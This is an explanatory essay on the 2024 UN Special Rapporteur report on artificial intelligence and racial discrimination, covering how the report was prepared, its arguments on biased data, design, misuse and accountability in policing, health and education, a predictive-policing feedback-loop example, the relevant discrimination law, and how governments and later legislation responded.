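# Ashwini K.P.'s 2024 United Nations report on artificial intelligence and racial discrimination

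## How the report came to be written

Ashwini K.P.'s *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024), a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) already perpetuates racial discrimination in policing, health care and education. It also argues that the widespread belief that technology is neutral allows this to continue.

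The report's long title is only the name of her office, so the report is easier to find by its document number, A/HRC/56/68. The Human Rights Council is the UN's main political body for human rights, with 47 member states elected by the General Assembly. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Council appoints to report on one subject or country. These experts serve in a personal capacity (The Wire, 2022) and do not speak for their governments. The UN pays them no salary. The Council asks its expert on racism for a report every year (para. 1), and the expert chooses the theme.

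A thematic report of this kind is not legally binding. Its recommendations are addressed to states, companies and the UN, and no court enforces them. Treaties bind the states that have ratified them, and the most relevant one here is the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (the Racial Discrimination Convention). A Special Rapporteur can tell states what she thinks such a treaty already requires of them, both in her report and at the "interactive dialogue", the Council session in which an expert presents a report and states and organisations respond.

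The post of UN Special Rapporteur on racism has existed since 1993, according to *Former UN Special Rapporteur on Racism*, a page from the Promise Institute at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles. The Human Rights Council renews the mandate for a few years at a time. Resolution 52/36 renewed it for three years in April 2023, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice's *HRC59*, and resolution 61/35 renewed it again in 2026.

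Ashwini K.P. is the sixth person to hold the post. The Council appointed her on 7 October 2022, after her predecessor, the Zambian legal scholar E. Tendayi Achiume, unexpectedly resigned before the end of her term. Ashwini started on 1 November. Her earlier career was in political science. Stanford APARC's event page *Global Perspective of Caste and Race Within UN Mechanisms* describes her as an activist and academic who had been an assistant professor at St. Joseph's College in India. A speaker biography on the events site Sched lists her main fields as social exclusion and discrimination based on race and descent, and mentions her work with groups representing Dalit women (Dalits are the people the caste system ranks lowest). She is not a technologist. Like most thematic reports, hers assembles other people's studies, news stories and submissions, and it contains no measurements of her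 own.

### Why she chose AI

Ashwini K.P. gives three reasons for writing the report in paragraph 5: her programme of work, her predecessor's reports, and the wider UN's interest in governing AI.

The programme is in A/HRC/53/60, her first thematic report to the Council, which sets out her strategy and initial priorities and discusses digital technology and racial discrimination in four paragraphs (50–53). She presented it on 10 July 2023, the date Nampijja (2023), in *The 53rd Session of the Human Rights Council*, gives for the debate. Delegations liked the digital focus, but most seem to have had online hate speech in mind. According to the official press summary, UN Geneva's *Special Rapporteur Says Israel’s Unlawful Carceral Practices in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (the title comes from another debate that afternoon), speakers asked how states could fight hate speech online and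 still protect freedom of expression. The summary does not mention AI.

In October 2023, Ashwini K.P. presented the UN General Assembly with A/78/538, a report on online racist hate speech that discusses AI as a tool for moderating social media posts. The 2024 report is the second in this series on digital technology, but its subject is the decisions that police forces, hospitals and schools make with the help of software.

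Ashwini K.P.'s predecessor, Achiume, had already covered much of this subject in three reports from 2020 and 2021, two of them about borders. The other, *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020), argued that technology is never neutral. The 2024 report makes much the same argument and quotes that passage at length in paragraph 7.

For the wider UN, a footnote lists the December 2023 interim report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI and three resolutions. The General Assembly adopted one of them, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024, while the Special Rapporteur was still collecting submissions. In paragraph 57 she complains that the interim report does not specifically mention racial bias, so part of her purpose was to bring race into the UN's discussion of AI.

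In paragraph 6, Ashwini also warns that regulation is not keeping pace with the rapid spread of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. She says even the new rules take too little account of AI's capacity to deepen systemic racism, by which she means laws, policies, practices and attitudes across institutions that together produce racial discrimination, intended or not. She acknowledges in the same paragraph that AI offers opportunities for innovation and inclusion.

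ChatGPT came out four weeks after Ashwini K.P. took up the post, and nothing like it was in wide use when Achiume wrote. Generative AI helps explain the 2024 report's urgency, but most of the cases in the report involve older kinds of system, such as facial recognition and software that predicts crime. The report discusses large language models in two paragraphs, both about education (paras. 47–48), and AI-made disinformation in one (para. 20).

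### The call for submissions

The Special Rapporteur issued a written call for input through the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She addressed it to UN member states, civil society groups, international organisations and national human rights institutions (para. 2). Respondents could e-mail reflections, lessons learned and examples until 31 March 2024, and could ask for confidentiality, according to Media Rights Agenda's *OHCHR Calls for Inputs on the Relationship Between AI and Racial Discrimination*.

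The call's main question was how AI and biased algorithms may lead to direct or indirect racial discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or criterion harms a group without mentioning it; US lawyers call this disparate impact. The call listed law enforcement, education, social media, health care, criminal justice, and immigration and border management as areas where respondents might look for discrimination, and they could add others. Ashwini also asked about national laws and policies against racism that results from AI, the protection of personal information, and ways to make companies respect human rights. *Response to United Nations Call for Input* (2024), by the foundation The London Story, reproduces the item on companies, which includes human rights due diligence. This means checking for harms to people's rights before and during use, and taking steps to prevent them.

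A question in that form draws out examples of harm. Respondents could have sent evidence that an algorithm had reduced discrimination, but the main question did not ask for it. Such a question is normal for a UN expert whose job is to find violations, but the replies cannot be used to estimate how common the harm is.

Ashwini K.P.'s footnotes cite ten submissions. She does not give the total, which may be higher because respondents could ask for confidentiality and she did not have to cite everyone. Three of the ten came from Brazil, Spain and the European Union, and one came from the Australian Human Rights Commission, a public body independent of the government. Five came from non-governmental organisations: Privacy International, The London Story, NetMission.Asia, AI for the People and InternetLab. The tenth came from a "group of experts from Brazil" whom the footnotes do not name. Silva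 and Silva's *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil*, published in May 2024, may be a version of that submission.

None of the ten comes from the government of the United States, India, the United Kingdom or Israel, although she criticises the use of AI in all four. She cites NetMission.Asia, a youth network concerned with internet governance, most often, in seven footnotes. Its submission is the only source for paragraph 55, where she writes that Australia, China, India and Japan have reportedly taken steps to regulate AI, "in some cases" through binding legislation. She does not say which cases, though two other submissions could have helped. The Australian commission had told her that Australia had no AI-specific legislation on racial discrimination, and The London Story had told her that India had no specific AI law.

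### From submission to report

The UN report's account of one Australian case differs from the submission it came from. In paragraph 20 of its *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission described an algorithm-based tool that the New South Wales Police used to identify people at risk of committing offences. The commission wrote that a disproportionately high number of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people had been subject to the tool, and that the programme had ended in 2023. The same case appears in paragraph 33 of the UN report, but there the use of the tool "reportedly led to" a disproportionately high number of police interactions with those communities. The Special Rapporteur thus turned a statement about who was subject to the programme into a claim about what it caused. She may well be right, since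 such a tool is meant to direct police attention, but the submission has no figures on police interactions before and after.

The UN report also took a more general remark from the commission, which had written in its paragraph 7 that the rise of generative AI created additional human rights concerns. Paragraph 11 of the UN report has a similar sentence and cites the commission in a footnote.

The UN report left out or weakened other parts of the submission. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until legislation with proper safeguards was in place. The UN report recommends only that states "consider prohibiting" systems with unacceptable human rights risks (para. 68(e)). The commission also wrote that the Delhi police used facial recognition in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 children with their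 parents in four days. It gave this example of a benefit alongside the use of the same kind of technology in 2020 to help arrest protesters. The UN report relies on the commission elsewhere but omits the example of the reunited children, and mentions the Delhi police only as users of a system that was reportedly accurate in 2 per cent of cases (para. 27).

The report used some parts of the submission from Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, more than others. *PI seeks to inform report on AI and racial discrimination* lists the submission's subjects as health, migration, welfare, employment, and facial recognition by police and companies. The report drew most on the health material and did not treat employment separately. The submission is a source for the passage on AI that detects skin cancer (para. 42), and the only source for the one on medical devices, including oximeters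 that overestimated blood oxygen in people with darker skin (para. 43). It also supplied evidence on privacy (para. 16) and on the exceptions for border control and policing in the European Union's AI Act (para. 56).

Privacy International had also asked for recommendations, and several of them have counterparts in paragraph 68: impact assessments, participation by affected communities, and a review that covers discrimination law, data protection and sectoral rules together. Many rights organisations were asking for the same things, and The London Story also wanted mandatory assessments, so these parts of the report can't safely be attributed to Privacy International.

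The London Story, an Indian diaspora organisation in The Hague, had less influence on the report. Much of its submission was about caste. It reported, for instance, that a chatbot asked for the names of twenty Indian doctors and professors gave mostly surnames from dominant Hindu castes. The UN report cites the submission only in a shared footnote, on the unconscious biases of people who design algorithms (para. 17). The word "caste" does not appear in the report, which is surprising given Ashwini K.P.'s field of research.

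### Consultation and research help

The only records of consultation are the written call and a footnote giving thanks for "research and analysis support" from the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School and, at Stanford Law School, from the International Human Rights and Conflict Resolution Clinic and the Stanford Center for Racial Justice. A law school clinic is a course in which students do legal work for outside clients under supervision. This is valuable help for an unpaid expert with a small staff. But all the research support Ashwini K.P. acknowledges came from two American universities, for a report in which she warns that the global North dominates the debate on AI (para. 58).

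Achiume had listed expert meetings and interviews among the sources for her 2020 report, but the 2024 report lists neither. Another of the UN Human Rights Council's expert bodies, the Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent, used a written call for input and an online expert meeting to prepare its own 2024 report on AI and racism, A/HRC/57/70. The Special Rapporteur may have held conversations that she did not record. She did draw on her visit to the United States from 31 October to 14 November 2023, which began the day after President Biden signed the executive order on AI that she mentions in paragraph 53. But nothing in the report shows that she questioned the developers or users of the systems she describes, or interviewed people harmed by them.

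### What she kept and what she left out

The report covers four of the six areas in the call, leaving out social media and immigration. Law enforcement and criminal justice share a chapter with "security", and education and health care have one each.

In paragraph 25, she refers readers to other reports for the areas hers leaves out: Achiume's two reports for borders, her own hate speech report for social media, and a report by the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty for welfare systems. She does this to avoid duplication, which is sensible, and UN reports have to be short. But the border reports date from 2020 and 2021 and the welfare report from 2019, so on those subjects readers must rely on work that predates the generative systems whose rapid spread she gives as a reason for concern.

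Under "security", the report adds a subject that was not on the call's list. Paragraphs 37–39 deal with autonomous weapons and with Israel's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. None of the ten submissions is a source for these paragraphs. The two articles used as sources for the Gaza passage were published on 3 April and 9 May 2024, after the call had closed, so this part of the report must have been written late in the drafting.

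The report is dated 3 June 2024, nine weeks after the deadline for submissions. This was late by UN standards, and a note on the first page attributes the delay to "circumstances beyond the submitter's control" without elaborating. The Council's session opened on 18 June, and the Special Rapporteur presented the report on 8 July. It was one of three she presented that day, according to ISHR's *HRC56* (2024), an account by the International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organisation that follows the Council. The other two covered her findings from the United States and the glorification of Nazism, and all three shared one interactive dialogue.

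## What the report argues

Ashwini K.P.'s central claim, in paragraph 8, is that the belief that technology is neutral "is allowing artificial intelligence to perpetuate racial discrimination". She therefore has to show both that AI systems discriminate and that a mistaken belief about them lets the discrimination continue.

After framing the issue (paras. 5–8), Ashwini K.P. describes four ways in which AI contributes to discrimination (paras. 9–23) and gives many examples (paras. 24–50). She then surveys regulation (paras. 51–58), sets out the human rights law (paras. 59–65) and ends with conclusions and recommendations (paras. 66–70).

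### The argument of 2020

The claim comes from Achiume, whose key finding in 2020 was that new digital technologies worsen existing inequities, many of them racial or ethnic (2020 report, para. 4). Sometimes people intend this, sometimes a system affects groups unequally without anyone intending it, and sometimes the two combine to affect every part of people's lives. She argued that this happens because technology reflects the interests of the people who shape it and the inequalities of the society around it (2020 report, paras. 12–14).

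It is less obvious how believing that technology is neutral could do harm, and this half of the central claim has much less support than the other. Ashwini K.P. says only that the assumption of neutrality drives a race to adopt AI without enough thought about whether it is necessary (para. 66). Achiume explained the harm more fully, arguing that people who think a tool is neutral don't look for the human choices inside it, so those choices escape reform (2020 report, para. 13). The belief may also affect the people who are supposed to check the tool. Judges in Buenos Aires approve 96 per cent of the outcomes suggested by Prometea, a program used in simple cases. Achiume worried that they defer to it because they presume it is objective (2020 report, para. 34). But the judges would also approve nearly every suggestion if the program were simply good at these cases, which include disputes over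 taxi licences. To tell the difference, someone would have to give the judges wrong suggestions and count how many they caught. The closest evidence in the 2024 report is a British finding that labelling an area a crime "hotspot" could prime officers to expect crime there (para. 32).

The 2024 report keeps Achiume's view of neutrality, her reading of the law and her call for mandatory assessments, but drops most of her account of money and power. Achiume pointed out that seven companies held two thirds of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms (2020 report, para. 15). She argued that in a racially unequal economy, the pursuit of profit will usually be compatible with that inequality and will often reinforce it (2020 report, para. 18). Ashwini has a paragraph on the duties of businesses (para. 65) but does not discuss profit. She leaves out Achiume's warning that better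 modelling will not "cure" discrimination, because the problem is mainly political, social and economic (2020 report, para. 14). She also leaves out Achiume's example of Dalit sanitation workers in India, whose jobs automation threatened (2020 report, para. 29). However, the legal definitions in the 2024 report include "descent" (paras. 12 and 59), which the committee that monitors the Racial Discrimination Convention reads as covering caste.

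Ashwini adds material on generative AI, education and autonomous weapons, and a survey of recent laws. Her most useful addition is the list of four ways AI can lead to racial discrimination. Achiume's earlier report discussed most of the same problems, but scattered them among its examples. Ashwini puts them in one list, which a regulator can also apply to systems developed after the report.

### Why separate harms count as one system

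Ashwini K.P. treats a wrongful arrest, a low exam grade and a missed diagnosis as connected failures because of how she defines systemic racism. Her definition, taken from an earlier UN report, covers private companies as well as state institutions, and she adds that racism in one domain reinforces racism in others (para. 12).

The report's examples suggest how this could work. When police patrol a district heavily, more of its residents have arrest records. Software that predicts who will offend uses those records (para. 33), and so do the tools that inform decisions about bail and sentencing (para. 35). A grading algorithm that draws on biased past marks can cost a pupil a university place or a job (para. 45), and a worse job may later mean a worse credit score. Each tool uses data that another institution helped to produce, as if the data were plain fact. An auditor who looked only at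 the sentencing software might find that it treats all criminal records alike, but would miss why some people have longer ones. This is why Ashwini asks states not to regulate AI in "siloed" ways (para. 68(b)).

Ashwini K.P. describes links between institutions but does not measure them, and none of her examples tracks the same people across institutions. Her definition of the system is so broad that almost any racial gap could count as part of it, and it can't be used to measure how much AI adds to an existing gap. It is more useful as a guide to where regulators should look than as evidence of cause.

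### Four ways AI contributes to discrimination

Ashwini K.P. begins with problems in data (paras. 13–16). A group can be harmed by appearing in the data too rarely or too often. A facial recognition system trained on few dark-skinned faces will be worse at telling them apart. When police search a database of mugshots, every photograph in it is another chance of a false match, so a group that the police have arrested more often is more exposed to error even if the software is equally accurate for all faces. Complete data can also record past prejudice. Adding more photographs or files helps when faces are missing, but doesn't correct the prejudice. Ashwini K.P. also includes privacy violations among the data problems (para. 16), for instance when health data reach the police without consent. These are wrong in themselves, but they don't explain why a prediction would be skewed.

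Design can introduce bias "even if the data fed into the algorithm are perfectly representative" (para. 17). Designers choose the variables, the thresholds and the definition of success. For example, a lender wants to know which applicants will repay (para. 18). Nobody can observe repayment in advance, so the designer uses credit scores as a proxy. Some racial groups have lower scores on average, in many cases because of earlier exclusion. With any cut-off, the lender will then refuse a larger share of their members, even though the system has no information about race.

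This example involves two different problems that Ashwini does not separate. The score may understate how reliably a group repays, perhaps because its members have short credit histories after having few chances to borrow. If so, the lender is turning away good customers, and a better measure would help both the lender and the applicants. Or the score may be accurate, because people with less wealth do default more often. A better measure would then not close the gap between groups, and the dispute is over whether a lender should bear the cost of an inequality it did not create.

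The choice of goal matters as much as the choice of measure. A sentencing tool designed to minimise new offences might, working as designed, recommend longer sentences, since people cannot reoffend while they are in prison (para. 35).

Deliberate use of AI to discriminate requires no technical fault (paras. 19–20). A government can aim an accurate system at one ethnic group, and greater accuracy makes the harm worse. Achiume's 2020 report gives the example of China's use of facial recognition to track the Uighur minority (para. 39), which the 2024 report omits. The category is important to the argument because it answers those who see AI discrimination as an engineering defect. A surveillance system could pass every test for equal error rates and still be used for persecution. Ashwini also includes disinformation in this category, such as fake images that political actors use to manipulate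 opinion along racial lines.

The last of these problems is accountability (paras. 21–23). When an official refuses someone a benefit, a court can read the file, question the official, and ask whether the refusal was deliberate and whether it was justified. An automated system may leave no comparable record. It may be a "black box", meaning that the people who use it or are affected by it cannot inspect the reasons for its decisions, and contracts and intellectual property law may keep outsiders from examining it. A person who suspects discrimination then has no evidence to bring to court.

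Paragraph 21 describes a real problem but explains it badly. Ashwini K.P. writes that decisions are hidden because some tools make them independently of humans, but a simple points system can also decide without a human, and anyone can read its rules. She also writes that algorithms are "constantly updating themselves" once they receive new data, which is untrue of many deployed models. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that deployed systems mostly learn in batches: developers train a model, use it, and add the results to the data for the next round. The model does not change between rounds, so an expert witness with access to it could rerun a claimant's case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human official. Some models would still be hard to explain because they are complex, but much of the evidence is missing because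 companies and agencies withhold it, which legislation can address.

The London Story's submission includes a case that would have helped her here. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that a police force using live facial recognition in public had breached equality law by failing to assess the risk of bias properly. A duty like that requires the authority to find out whether its system discriminates, so the person scanned does not have to prove it without access to the system.

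### A feedback loop in numbers

Ashwini K.P. writes that systems with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, can "replicate and deepen existing disparities" (para. 15). Paragraph 32 applies this idea to police patrols, where the rule for sending out patrols determines whether the loop replicates a disparity or deepens it.

As a made-up example, suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 crimes on record in A and 40 in B. Patrols add 20 records a month, split between the districts in proportion to the time officers spend in each.

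| How patrols are sent | New records a month (A and B) | Total after five months (A and B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 and 10 | 110 and 90 | 55% |
| In proportion to past records | 12 and 8 | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 20 and 0 | 160 and 40 | 80% |

If police patrol the two districts equally, the records slowly become more accurate. If they patrol in proportion to the records, the split stays at 60:40, and the new data seem to confirm the old. If they send every patrol to the district with more records, the disparity grows each month. None of this requires anyone to be prejudiced or to know who lives in each district.

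Ensign and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which the records are an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day they draw a ball to decide where the only officer goes, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When two districts have equal crime, each one's long-run share of the balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers, so patrols don't reliably even out. If the urn starts with 60 balls for one district and 40 for the other, the first district's long-run share averages 60 per cent and will usually fall between about 50 and 70.

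The milder rule is also dangerous when crime rates differ slightly between districts. If a visit to one district has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to the other has an 11 per cent chance, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second. Crimes reported by residents weaken this effect but do not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues also found a fix. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one district, the system should discard 90 per cent of the crimes that officers find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other. The estimates then settle on the true crime rates. This counts somewhat against Achiume's doubts about technical fixes. But those doubts may still hold, because the proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. The fix may fail if officers arrest people in one district for what they ignore in another.

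Feedback loops can also occur without AI. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared predictive software with the older practice of "hot spots" policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers to high-crime areas. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some runs the skew was towards White neighbourhoods, so which group is harmed depends on the city and the data. Paragraphs 31 and 32 therefore describe a real mechanism, but a city that went back to hot spots policing would still have it.

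### From unequal effect to a breach of the law

Human rights law covers all of this because, under it, discrimination does not require a motive. Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) counts a distinction between people, including an exclusion or a preference, as racial discrimination if it rests on their ethnic or national origin, descent, colour or race and if its "purpose or effect" is to impair their equal enjoyment of rights. Article 2 obliges states to change laws that have such an effect and to end discrimination by "any persons, group or organization", which includes private developers. Article 6 gives victims a right to a remedy.

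Ashwini K.P. concludes that states have a duty to act on discrimination whether or not it was intentional (para. 61). The data and design problems can therefore be treaty violations even if nobody meant to discriminate. The black box also becomes less of an obstacle, because a claimant who relies on effect needs figures showing how the system treats different groups, but not proof of intent. But intent still matters in some national courts, including in constitutional equality claims in the United States.

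She is right about intent, but an unequal effect is not automatically discrimination, and paragraph 61 doesn't say what else a claimant must show. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had addressed this four months earlier in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia. *Separate Opinion of Judge Iwasawa* (Iwasawa, 2024) quotes the test from paragraph 196 of the judgment. A neutral-looking measure can be racial discrimination if convincing evidence shows that it harms one racial or ethnic group more than others, unless something unrelated to race or the other prohibited grounds explains the difference. The committee that monitors the Convention similarly asks whether a disparate impact is "unjustifiable". The 2024 report cites neither test, although paragraph 23 mentions in passing that courts ask whether a decision was justifiable.

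A lender would say that its refusals reflect credit histories and have nothing to do with race. Ashwini would presumably reply that systemic racism helped to produce those histories, so the explanation does relate to race. The Court's wording could support either side. Iwasawa quotes the UN committee on discrimination against women, which says that a neutral measure can discriminate when it fails to address existing inequalities, and this favours Ashwini's view. The Court took a narrower view on the facts, finding that the political opposition of Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians to Russia could explain any unequal effect of the physical violence against them. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Ukraine v Russian Federation* criticises the Court for treating ethnic origin as separate from political opinion. If judges take the same approach to AI, many of the proxies in the 2024 report could survive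 a legal challenge.

### What states should do

In paragraph 66, Ashwini K.P. recalls that her predecessor told states to reject a "colour-blind" approach, which treats everyone the same and avoids explicit analysis by race. Three sentences later she refers to "prior calls for a 'colour-blind' approach", but she means calls against one. A reader who saw only that later sentence would think she held the opposite position.

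Ashwini K.P. argues that someone must compare a model's results by race, because deleting the race column leaves all the proxies in place and removes the means of detecting them. Rejecting colour-blindness in this way does not require putting race into the model, and one of her own examples is a childbirth calculator that did harm because it adjusted its predictions by race (para. 41). She therefore recommends that states collect data broken down by racial and ethnic group (para. 68(k)), which Achiume had noted that some European Union countries prohibit (2020 report, para. 49). Such data can also endanger the people they describe, so paragraph 68(l) adds safeguards such as privacy and letting people self-identify.

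The most demanding recommendation is 68(d), which calls for a legally binding duty to carry out human rights due diligence on all AI technologies, with explicit criteria for racial bias. Achiume had asked for mandatory assessments only where public authorities adopt a system (2020 report, para. 56). A duty covering all AI would include chess programs, and a regulator would need a way to sort systems by risk. Ashwini also wants the assessments to include thresholds for bias, but does not say how large a gap would be too large, or whether to measure it in errors, refusals or something else. Much would depend on those choices under the Court's test.

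Voluntary standards may supplement binding rules but should not replace them (para. 68(c)). People should be able to appeal to a body that involves human review and can deal with racial discrimination (para. 68(g)). States should avoid exceptions in their rules that could lead to violations (para. 68(i)). This recommendation is aimed at the kind of exemption legislators grant to police and border agencies.

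In recommendation 68(e), the Special Rapporteur asks states only to "consider prohibiting" the most dangerous systems, which is oddly weak by comparison. Those systems include ones that "violate the prohibition of racial discrimination", yet article 2 of the Convention already says that states "shall prohibit and bring to an end" racial discrimination by anyone. For a system that has been shown to discriminate, the Special Rapporteur is asking for less than the treaty requires.

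## How governments and others responded

The governments that responded to Ashwini K.P. on 8 July 2024 mostly accepted that AI can discriminate by race, but they said much less about her criticism of their own laws and police forces.

The UN Human Rights Council issued no summary records for the first 33 meetings of that session, according to the catalogue entry for its *Summary record of the 34th meeting* (2024). The debate took place two days before the 34th meeting, so most of the available statements are ones that delegations chose to publish. No published statement by Israel or the United States has turned up, although the report criticises both. The debate also covered two other reports, so delegations could speak without mentioning AI.

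### The statements of July 2024

The European Union gave the fullest answer. In *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), its delegation agreed that AI can contribute to racial discrimination through flawed data sets, badly designed algorithms and deliberate misuse. These are three of the four problems the report describes, and the delegation did not mention the fourth, accountability. It offered the EU's AI Act as the remedy and listed practices the Act bans, such as harmful "social scoring" of individuals.

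Ashwini K.P. had already welcomed the EU's AI Act but criticized its exceptions for policing, immigration and border control, which she thought could entrench "existing racial hierarchies" (para. 56). The EU delegation didn't respond to that criticism, and ended by asking what other good practices she had found.

Australia's delegate was "deeply concerned" by the findings, according to the foreign ministry's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024). The delegate called for representative data and diverse development teams, and said Australia was exploring mandatory guardrails for AI. The statement does not mention the report's only Australian case, the New South Wales police tool.

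The Netherlands was the only one of these governments to accept a finding about itself. The report mentions cases, including a Dutch one, in which students of African descent had to shine lights in their faces before exam software would recognise them (para. 50). The Dutch delegate called such findings "of utmost importance" and said that the national coordinator against discrimination and racism was dealing with these issues, but he announced no new measures (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *Racism*, 2024).

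India rejected the criticism of its police. The report had cited the 2 per cent accuracy figure for Delhi's facial recognition system and mentioned a greater risk of false arrest for minorities (para. 27). In the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 9* (2024), the Indian delegate called the report's observation on Indian law enforcement "misleading" and blamed "biased and motivated inputs". India had some grounds to question the sourcing, since the passage relies on an Amnesty International campaign to ban facial recognition. But the delegate didn't offer another accuracy figure or mention AI. She cited the Indian constitution's prohibition of racial discrimination, which doesn't address how the system works in practice.

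Brazil spoke for a group of Latin American countries. According to ISHR, Brazil's representative asked for data broken down by group, to legitimise the use of AI and to combat systemic racism, and raised AI's impact on people of African descent, Indigenous peoples and migrants. Two Brazilian organisations, Redes da Maré and Conexão G, used the same debate to press their government for deep police reforms.

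In her report, Ashwini K.P. describes Israeli cameras in Hebron that reportedly feed a database of Palestinians, most of whom never consented to be in it, and she says this surveillance worsens "apartheid" (para. 29). Iran's ambassador, Ali Bahreini, also accused Israel of apartheid in a *Joint Statement* (2024) for an unnamed group of countries, but he didn't mention AI. He called for an arms embargo and cited a 1975 General Assembly resolution, revoked in 1991, that equated Zionism with racism.

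### What became of the laws

Governments' record on legislation is better evidence of their views than a short speech in Geneva. The report surveyed national and regional rules in paragraphs 52–56, and several of the measures it welcomed did not last.

| Place | In the 2024 report | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14110, voluntary company pledges and state laws | President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
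| European Union | AI Act, newly passed | The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 |
| Canada | Draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | The bill died in January 2025 when the session of Parliament ended |
| Brazil | Pending bill | The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies |
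| Australia | Unspecified steps | The government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 and set them aside in December 2025 |
| Japan | Unspecified steps | Parliament passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and sets no penalties |
| India | Unspecified steps | The government issued voluntary guidelines in November 2025 |

Ashwini K.P. welcomed the American executive order but regretted that it did not explicitly mention racial discrimination (para. 53). Its legal form proved a bigger weakness, since a new president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

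The report describes Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment simply as a tool (para. 54), but a Treasury Board directive requires federal departments to complete it before they automate decisions about people.

The report also lists China among the countries that have reportedly taken steps, but gives no details. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, when choosing training data and designing algorithms. As written, this is close to what Ashwini K.P. wants, but the rules cover services that companies offer to the public and do not limit police surveillance of the Uighurs.

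### Unequal effects without intent

The United States has made the clearest break with the report since 2024. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority.

In a disparate-impact case under US employment law, the claimant first shows a gap between groups. Regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's pass rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. If hiring software passes 60 of every 100 White applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is two thirds, so the gap is large enough to count. The employer can then defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative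 with a smaller gap.

The best argument for Trump's order is that fear of such cases may lead employers to treat individuals differently because of their race. Groups differ in age, schooling and where they live, so almost any useful test will produce some gap, and a company that fears a lawsuit may quietly adjust its results until the numbers match. This is a real danger if a gap alone is enough to lose a case, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that lets employers justify the gap.

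Trump applied the argument to AI in December 2025, in an order against state AI laws. He said Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. That could happen if a regulator demanded equal outcomes for groups that really do differ in what the model is meant to predict. But if a model underestimates one group, correcting the error makes the results more equal and more accurate. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, required reasonable care against discrimination and did not demand equal outcomes.

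The case for looking at effects rather than intent is particularly strong with software. A model has no motives, and its developer may never have thought about race, so a law that required intent would not cover most of the proxies in the report. Developers can also often build several models that are about equally accurate but refuse different people. These models are easy to compare, so asking developers to use the one with the smallest racial gap is more reasonable than asking the same of human interviewers.

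Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Trump's order cannot repeal that statute, so workers can still sue on that basis. The United States has also been a party since 1994 to the Racial Discrimination Convention, which covers discrimination in "purpose or effect". However, it declared on joining that the treaty would not be directly enforceable in its courts.

Other governments in the survey are closer to Ashwini K.P. on this point. EU law has prohibited indirect racial discrimination in employment and several other fields since 2000, unless the rule that causes it is objectively justified. Canada's failed bill covered AI output that put people at a disadvantage "directly or indirectly and without justification". Both allow justification as a defence, which she hardly discusses.

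### Whether better data and engineering are enough

Australia's statement is an example of the engineering view. If a system fails for people with dark skin because its developers trained it on too few pictures of them, the developers can collect more, retest the system and measure the improvement, and nobody has to agree on a theory of systemic racism first. A government can also require such tests across a whole industry, which is much easier than changing the society that produced the data. This approach could work well for the Dutch exam software, because the students wanted the system to recognise them.

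Better data would not help the Palestinians in Hebron, who object to being in the database at all. It would not fix the emotion-recognition systems in schools either, unless facial expressions do show what a child feels. Ashwini K.P. reports that such systems attribute anger and contempt more often to people of African descent (para. 50). She also objects that monitoring children's emotions invades every pupil's privacy, and equal error rates would not change that.

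The disagreement is partly about what to ask first. Engineers usually start with a system that someone has decided to use and try to make it work equally well for everyone. Ashwini K.P. wants governments to ask first whether they need the system (para. 66). Neither the EU nor Australia addressed that question in July 2024, although the EU's bans settle it for a few uses.

### Whether the law should be colour-blind

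Supporters of colour-blind law say that a person has a right to be judged as an individual, whatever has happened to others of the same race. The US Supreme Court's majority took this view in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious university admissions, writing that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Another argument is that later rulers can misuse records of race or religion that a government collected for good reasons, as the German occupiers of the Netherlands did when they used Dutch population registers to find Jews. France restricts ethnic statistics, and its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic or racial origin.

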